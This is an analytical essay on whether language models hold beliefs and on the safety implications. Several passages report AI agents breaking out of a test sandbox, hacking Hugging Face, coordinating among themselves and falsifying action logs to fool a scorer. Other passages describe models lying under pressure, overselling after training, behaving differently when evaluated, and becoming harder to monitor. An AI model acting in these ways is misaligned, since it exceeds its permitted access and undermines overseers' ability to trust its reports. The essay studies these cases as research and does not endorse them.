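Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each statement in a set, they record p, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. They also record whether the model claims in its reply that the statement is true or false. Their Bullshit Index is

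BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average p of those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Because r is a correlation, it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of supporting 5G. If it tells customers that the first two support it and the others don't, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it says that only the first and third do, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. If it says that only the last two do, r is about −0.99 and the index is 0.01 again. This is because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. An honest mistake also scores low, since the index compares claims with the model's beliefs rather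 than the facts.

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when post-training rewards a model for pleasing people. They used 3,600 shopping scenarios in which the assistant had information about the products but the customer could see only the price. In some scenarios, this information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In others, it showed that the product lacked the feature or left the matter open. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

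| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the information and the model's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers found that the model's claims reflected its beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, less closely than before, although it hadn't become much more confused about the products. This weaker link between claims and beliefs is roughly what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

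Before the training, most of the model's claims matched its information in all three conditions, which is evidence against the view that everything a language model writes is equally indifferent to truth. The figures from after the training show how easily the wrong reward can weaken this link. But the researchers tested the effect of training on only two small Llama models, and rewarding immediate satisfaction obviously encourages overselling. A reward for claims that turned out to be correct might have had the opposite effect.

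The index also works poorly for some liars. A seller who knew exactly which phones had 5G, but said nearly all of them did, could score as indifferent to the truth. By the usual definition, he would be lying about the phones that didn't have it. If he said every phone had 5G, the index would be undefined, because there would be no negative claims to average.

A sentence can also mislead without being false. Liang and colleagues counted examples of paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. They report that the training made paltering more frequent and more harmful. They used a language model to identify paltering and other forms of bullshit, such as vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters hardly agreed with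 one another, so the counts are rough.

### Does a model believe anything?

The index treats the probability of an answer token as a belief, which is open to question. Millière and Buckner describe an objection by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that the probability of some text isn't the same as a degree of belief in what the text means. A model might give "yes" a high probability partly because questions worded that way usually get that answer. Keeling and Street also distrust the alternatives, because a model's stated confidence is itself randomly sampled text and the spread of its repeated answers depends on the temperature the user chose.

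Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think there is strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board. But a belief is more than a representation, because it combines with desires to produce actions. For example, someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two theories of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, a system has them if attributing them is the best explanation of its behaviour. On this theory, the best case for models having beliefs and desires comes from agents that write software. Such an agent divides a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the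 tests to pass. According to representationalism, a belief has to be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether models have beliefs in this second sense, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

There are several reasons for doubt. A software agent gets its goals from the user's instructions and often starts a new session with no memory of the last one. Its behaviour also depends on pretraining, post-training and instructions, which may conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious problem. A slight change to the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and it is hard to see how something that changes so easily could be a belief.

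Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model could have beliefs and desires yet give different answers in different conversations. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, but not always say what it believes, in which case it would sometimes be lying. They don't commit to either explanation, and conclude that the evidence for beliefs and desires is suggestive but not decisive.

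If a model distinguishes internally between true and false statements, a probe might be able to detect the difference and work as a lie detector. Some researchers reported in 2023 that they had found such a distinction. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements. Millière and Buckner explain that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on their negations. A probe that had only learned to recognise familiar pairings, such as Paris and France, would fail in this way, because "Paris is not in France" contains the same pairing.

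Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting an internal state as something like a belief. The state should generally be accurate, it should be consistent with the model's other such states, the same method should detect it across different topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. They think current methods don't meet this standard. That is a good reason to distrust lie detectors for language models, but it doesn't show that the models have no beliefs.

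### Honest but wrong, or right but dishonest

Owain Evans and colleagues distinguished truthfulness from honesty in *Truthful AI* (2021). An AI system is truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it avoids stating things it doesn't believe. If a model believes the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and repeats it, the model is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues proposed standards based mainly on truthfulness, because people can check a statement against the facts without first deciding whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

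A model can score higher on a test of truthfulness just by having learned more facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore tried to measure honesty separately. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. This definition doesn't require finding the belief inside the network.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). In one prompt, the model has a reason to say something false about it. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program makes two comparisons:

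- honesty: the answer under pressure compared with the neutral answer
- accuracy: the neutral answer compared with the fact

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. In one, the model has private information and instructions that encourage it to give the user a false account. In others, it has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, invent statistics, or decide whether to stand by a falsehood it has already told.

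Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Evasive answers didn't count as lies, and no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or shown no clear belief in at least 27%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models of different sizes. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the drop in honesty. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, it is treated as having no belief to contradict, so its answers can't be counted as lies. A small model with little knowledge may therefore seem more honest than it is.

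Whether all these answers are lies is also debatable. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which someone could plausibly use the output to deceive people, but didn't test for an intention to mislead. If a user asks for a false press statement and the model writes it, the model hasn't deceived the user. It is more like a ghostwriter, and the person who publishes the statement is the one who lies to the public.

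When a model gives one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure, MASK counts the second as a lie, but a sceptic could conclude that the model has no stable belief. Ren and colleagues can reply that the neutral answers agreed with one another and that models said afterwards that they had lied. The agreement is better evidence than the admissions, because models are often wrong about what they have just done. But the pressure might have made the model switch characters, rather than made one character say something it didn't believe.

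### Words that no person composed

Courts can decide who is responsible for what a chatbot writes without settling whether the chatbot has beliefs. They can examine what the people and companies involved knew and how careful they were.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket. Another page on the site correctly said that passengers couldn't claim it after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

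In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada hadn't explained what kind of program the chatbot was, but the tribunal could decide the case without knowing.

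A person who passes on a model's words can also be responsible for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 because they did not check the citations and continued to stand by them after the other side questioned whether the cases existed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater similarly suggest that the person using ChatGPT may be the bullshitter.

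In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist named Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It told him that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and didn't publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

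The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and hadn't believed the claim, so in this context a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters had suffered no actual loss. He also hadn't shown that OpenAI's conduct was negligent, and the judge refused to treat releasing a program that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself.

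Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He couldn't show either. These two states of mind resemble those of Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter, but the judge looked for them in the company, not in ChatGPT. If other courts follow this approach, someone seriously harmed by a chatbot's false claim may have no remedy when the developer took reasonable care and nobody else repeated the claim.

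*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned harm that didn't depend on a false statement. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was dangerously designed and that the companies had been negligent.

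Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should count as speech. She allowed most of the case to continue, including claims that the app was a defective product, to the extent that they concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. One alleged defect was that the app didn't confirm users' ages.

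At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the judge had not found the companies at fault. They agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before a trial could decide whether they were at fault or an appeal court could rule on whether the output was speech. A trial of the design claims would have examined what the companies built and what risks they should have foreseen, so Garcia wouldn't have had to prove that the chatbot understood what it was saying to her son.

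## What does "the model doesn't know what it's saying" imply for safety?

People draw different conclusions about safety from the claim that a model doesn't know what it's saying. Some think it means the model is harmless. Others think it means that nobody should trust the model, that it can't deceive anyone, or that developers can ignore what it understands and just test how it behaves.

### "So it's harmless"

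Someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous answer comes to the same harm whether the chatbot misunderstood the question or understands nothing at all. Nicholas Tiller, a medical researcher in California, put 250 health questions to five chatbots. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they got just over half right, and he judged one in five of the wrong answers dangerous, or nearly one in ten of all the answers.

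Software can also act on a model's text before anyone reads it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. When the model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model continues. A wrong prediction can then delete a file or send a payment.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark, ExploitGym, to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a test program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

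OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' messages and chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

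Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They had already worked out the flags by an unintended route, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained that way. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, though it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. The version of the scorer that OpenAI was running never checked how flags were obtained, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

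In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's later findings don't support the claim that it didn't know. Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and joined anyway. One agent quoted by OpenAI wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and shortly afterwards, "Yet goal solution." These transcripts don't prove that the agents understood what they were doing, because a chain of thought isn't always an accurate account of what produced an action, and METR had to read so much text that it relied on AI tools it calls often unreliable. But if the agents didn't understand, then a system can coordinate a break-in over several days without understanding it, so a lack of understanding doesn't protect against such attacks.

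The way OpenAI scored the test may have encouraged the cheating. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Trying to cheat therefore couldn't lower its grade, just as guessing can't lower a model's score on a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know".

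The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. As in Garcia's case, the allegations concern the company's conduct, not what its software understood.

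### "So nobody should trust it"

People trust a thermometer because its readings are usually right, even though it doesn't understand temperature. Whether to trust a model likewise depends on how often it is right about the subject in question and whether its users can tell when it is wrong.

Users often can't tell whether a model knows what it's saying, because they judge by the writing. The tendency to assume that there is a mind behind fluent text is called the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, but after exchanging a few messages with it she asked him to leave the room. So telling people that a chatbot doesn't understand them may not stop them from treating it as though it does.

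In a study at MIT, 300 people judged answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system had written them (Digital Health Insights, 2025). According to PsyPost, they trusted inaccurate AI answers as much as the doctors' answers and said they would be likely to follow the AI's potentially harmful advice. This is good evidence that people trust well-written text, but not of the ELIZA effect, since the participants didn't know which answers came from a machine.

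Confident wording also affects whether people rely on a model's answer. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, describes an experiment by Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues, in which people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. When the opening expressed certainty, nearly 90% of people relied on it. When it expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. Such warnings help people only if the model sounds doubtful when it is likely to be wrong.

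A chatbot's tone often doesn't show whether its answer is correct. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were usually right, but TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that they gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

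Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people than most chatbots. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how accurate they were. Oumi entered the SimpleQA questions as Google searches, first in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The answers were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to the New York Times article, which also appeared as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

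Oumi also checked whether the pages each Overview linked to supported its claims. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives figures for 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both months.

| Overview | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

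The newspaper gave 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all 158. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. These percentages show how often a careful reader who followed the links could not have confirmed everything in the summary. They aren't error rates, because an unsupported claim can still be true. The rate probably depends a lot on the questions and the method of checking. In Oumi's larger February sample, a third of all claims lacked support, but *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports another analysis that put the figure at one in nine.

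The New York Times calculated that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an AI Overview. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites estimates that 43% or 48% of searches do, which would reduce the total to between 22 and 25 million.

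Even that assumes Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, which is unlikely. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the test consists of questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 1%, the total would be about 2.5 million an hour. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the study didn't compare Overviews with what people would have learned from an ordinary page of links, some of which are wrong too.

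Google objected that the benchmark contains errors, that one AI system was marking another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on Google's corrected version of SimpleQA, and that people checked a small sample of the marking by hand. These replies reasonably answer the first two objections but not the third.

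These systems almost always get a question such as the capital of Australia right, so "Nobody should trust it" is too strong there. It is sound advice for a question about a medicine, because one wrong answer could do serious harm and may look just like a right one. The companies can't leave all the checking to users, either. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports one ruling that made Google responsible for the content of its summaries.

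### "So it can't deceive anyone"

On a demanding definition, deceiving someone means intentionally making them believe something you believe is false. This requires beliefs, intentions and some idea of what the other person thinks. If a model has none of these, it can't deceive anyone in this sense, although its users can still end up with false beliefs.

Biologists use the word "deception" more loosely. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and male wasps carry pollen between the flowers as they try to mate with them. The orchid has no beliefs, but it has this shape and smell because they fooled wasps in the past. A minimal definition of deception for AI works the same way. A system deceives people if it regularly gives them false beliefs because those beliefs lead to some result that its training or task favours. Peter Park and colleagues proposed a definition of this kind in 2023.

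The minimal definition doesn't count every falsehood as deception. A model that guesses a birthday isn't deceiving anyone, because no outcome depends on the reader believing that date. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained does count as deceptive, because customers who believed its false claims were more satisfied.

The ExploitGym agents are a harder case. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% did so, in what appeared to be small tests. Whenever they wrote about their reasons, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. It isn't obvious that a scoring program has beliefs, so one could argue that nobody was deceived, even on the minimal definition. But the investigators relied on the same records, and METR can't rule out that it missed larger falsifications. Anyone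 who supervises agents by reading records of their actions faces this problem, whether or not it counts as deception.

Several safety concerns remain even if models have no beliefs. A model can learn to mislead users in ways that earn it good ratings, fake the results of its work, or score below its ability on a test when a high score would lead to restrictions. In each case, researchers can look for the false impression and for the reward or goal that favours it.

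Other concerns depend on more than the minimal definition. A model that behaved well for months so that it could seize an opportunity later would need an aim that stayed the same across many conversations, and some representation of its own situation. Models' answers shift with small changes in wording, which is a reason to doubt that current models have such stable aims. But whether they do is a factual question that doesn't depend on whether they are conscious or mean anything by their words.

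The demanding definition is still useful for deciding whom to blame, because a company that knowingly released a misleading model might meet it even if the model didn't.

### "So forget about understanding and test the behaviour"

This is the most reasonable of the four conclusions. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose can ask it a thousand questions and count the wrong answers, without needing a theory of meaning. Counting also guards against overrating a model because its text is fluent, or dismissing it after one silly answer.

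But a test has to measure the right behaviour. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. They tried to identify the problem in medical scenarios and decide what to do about it, using either a chatbot or any sources they liked. Models get almost perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and in this study they did better on their own than the people they were helping. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people with a chatbot identified the problem about 35% of the time. Most of the others used a search engine, and those who did were right more than 40% of the time. The chatbots dated from late 2024, so newer ones might do better, but the researchers think the difficulty lay mostly in the interaction with people and not in the models'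 medical knowledge. The exams measure what a model does with a complete description of a case, which patients seldom provide, so the study is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them.

A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently during a test. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. The model then began adding them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but the same mechanism could make a model more careful in tests than in use. Its test results would then be accurate but misleading about how it behaves elsewhere.

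Tests also cover only a sample of situations. The models that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan often failed once the researchers closed a few streets. Examining the models' internal maps revealed this weakness. Testing them with closed streets did too, but someone first had to think of that test, and looking inside a model can suggest which tests to run.

Finally, a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what to change.

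### One wrong dose with four causes

Suppose the highest safe dose of a medicine is 5 milligrams a day, and a chatbot tells a user who asks about it, "You can take up to 50 milligrams a day." This example is invented, but each of the four causes below has produced errors in real systems.

The first possibility is a gap in the model's knowledge. Few pages in the training data mentioned the medicine, so the model wrote a number that looks like a dose. If the developer asks the question ten times, the answers will probably vary (50, 20, 5, 100). The developer can fix this by having the model look up the dose in an official leaflet or by training it to say that it doesn't know.

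In the second case, the chatbot searched the web and found a joke. The journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily this can happen by publishing a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had invented. A day later, according to the Miami Herald article, Google's AI Overview listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. With a joke about the medicine in its search results, the chatbot might answer "50" all ten times, then "5" when the developer switches the search off. As with the glue on the pizza, rewarding "I don't know" would do little here. Checking that the answer matches its source wouldn't help either, because it does match. The system has to judge whether the source is reliable, or use only approved medical sources for doses.

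A third possibility is that the model is playing a hostile character. Training on wrong answers to medical questions can cause this kind of emergent misalignment, in which case the developer would find bad advice about money and cars as well as medicine. Giving this model the official leaflet might not help, since a malicious character could ignore it. The developer has to either find and remove the training examples that caused the change, or keep them but have the requests explicitly ask for wrong answers. Researchers call the second method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic used it in its experiment on cheating.

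In the fourth case, the network represents the right dose, but the model writes the wrong one for some other reason. The user might have asked, "It's 50 milligrams, isn't it?", and training on human ratings might have made the model too likely to agree. When the developer asks the question neutrally, the model answers "5" every time, and its other answers are polite and sensible. More medical data won't fix this, because the model already has the information. The developer has to change what the training rewards and test the model with users who suggest wrong answers.

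These causes can overlap. A malicious character may also have the right dose available, and a model that doesn't know the dose is probably easier to talk into a wrong one. The developer can partly separate the causes by repeating the question, turning off search, changing the subject and rewording the request. These are all behavioural tests, but someone who thinks only about the error rate would have no reason to choose them.

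A program could stop all four errors, whatever their cause, by comparing every dose the chatbot writes with a pharmacy database and blocking any that is too high. Where such a check is possible, it is probably the best protection, and this is an argument for ignoring what happens inside the model. But the check works only for facts in a database, so the hostile character could still give bad advice about everything else.

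### What each safety measure assumes

Each of the usual safety measures assumes something about what a model knows or represents. The table lists each measure's assumption and a version of the wrong dose that the measure could miss.

| Measure | What it assumes | A wrong dose it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring that rewards abstention | The model has some signal of when it is likely to be wrong | One the model found on a web page or learned as a common myth |
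| Checking claims against sources | Nothing about the model's knowledge, but the sources must be right | One copied correctly from a joke |
| Content filters | Nothing about the model's knowledge, but the harm must be visible in the words | Any of them, if the answer is polite |
| Persona training | The model has learned what a careful, honest adviser is like and acts like one in new situations | One the model has simply never learned |
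| Internal probes | The network represents the right answer, or its own uncertainty, in a form researchers can find | One for which the network has neither |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The model writes down the reasoning that matters | One it reaches without writing out the reason |

Content filters and source checks don't depend on whether a model understands what it says, so people who think a model is only a text predictor can consistently use them, but they should expect less from the other four. For example, if a model has no internal signal of its own uncertainty, rewarding it for abstaining will teach it only which kinds of question to avoid. The experiments on small open models showed that the strength of this signal differs between models, so a developer has to measure it in each one.

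Persona training instead relies on a model connecting descriptions of a character with how that character behaves. There is some direct evidence that models can do this. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Descriptions of a careful adviser might change a model's behaviour in the same way, but they can't supply a dose the model has never learned.

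The Hugging Face incident is evidence of both the value and the limits of chain-of-thought monitoring. The investigators learned what the agents were trying to do largely by reading their reasoning. METR reports that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from earlier training and found that agents had been breaking these rules more and more often. This evidence existed before the attack, but OpenAI's monitoring hadn't alerted the people who could have acted on it.

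Later models may include less of what matters in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning therefore have to check that each new model's reasoning still shows what they need.
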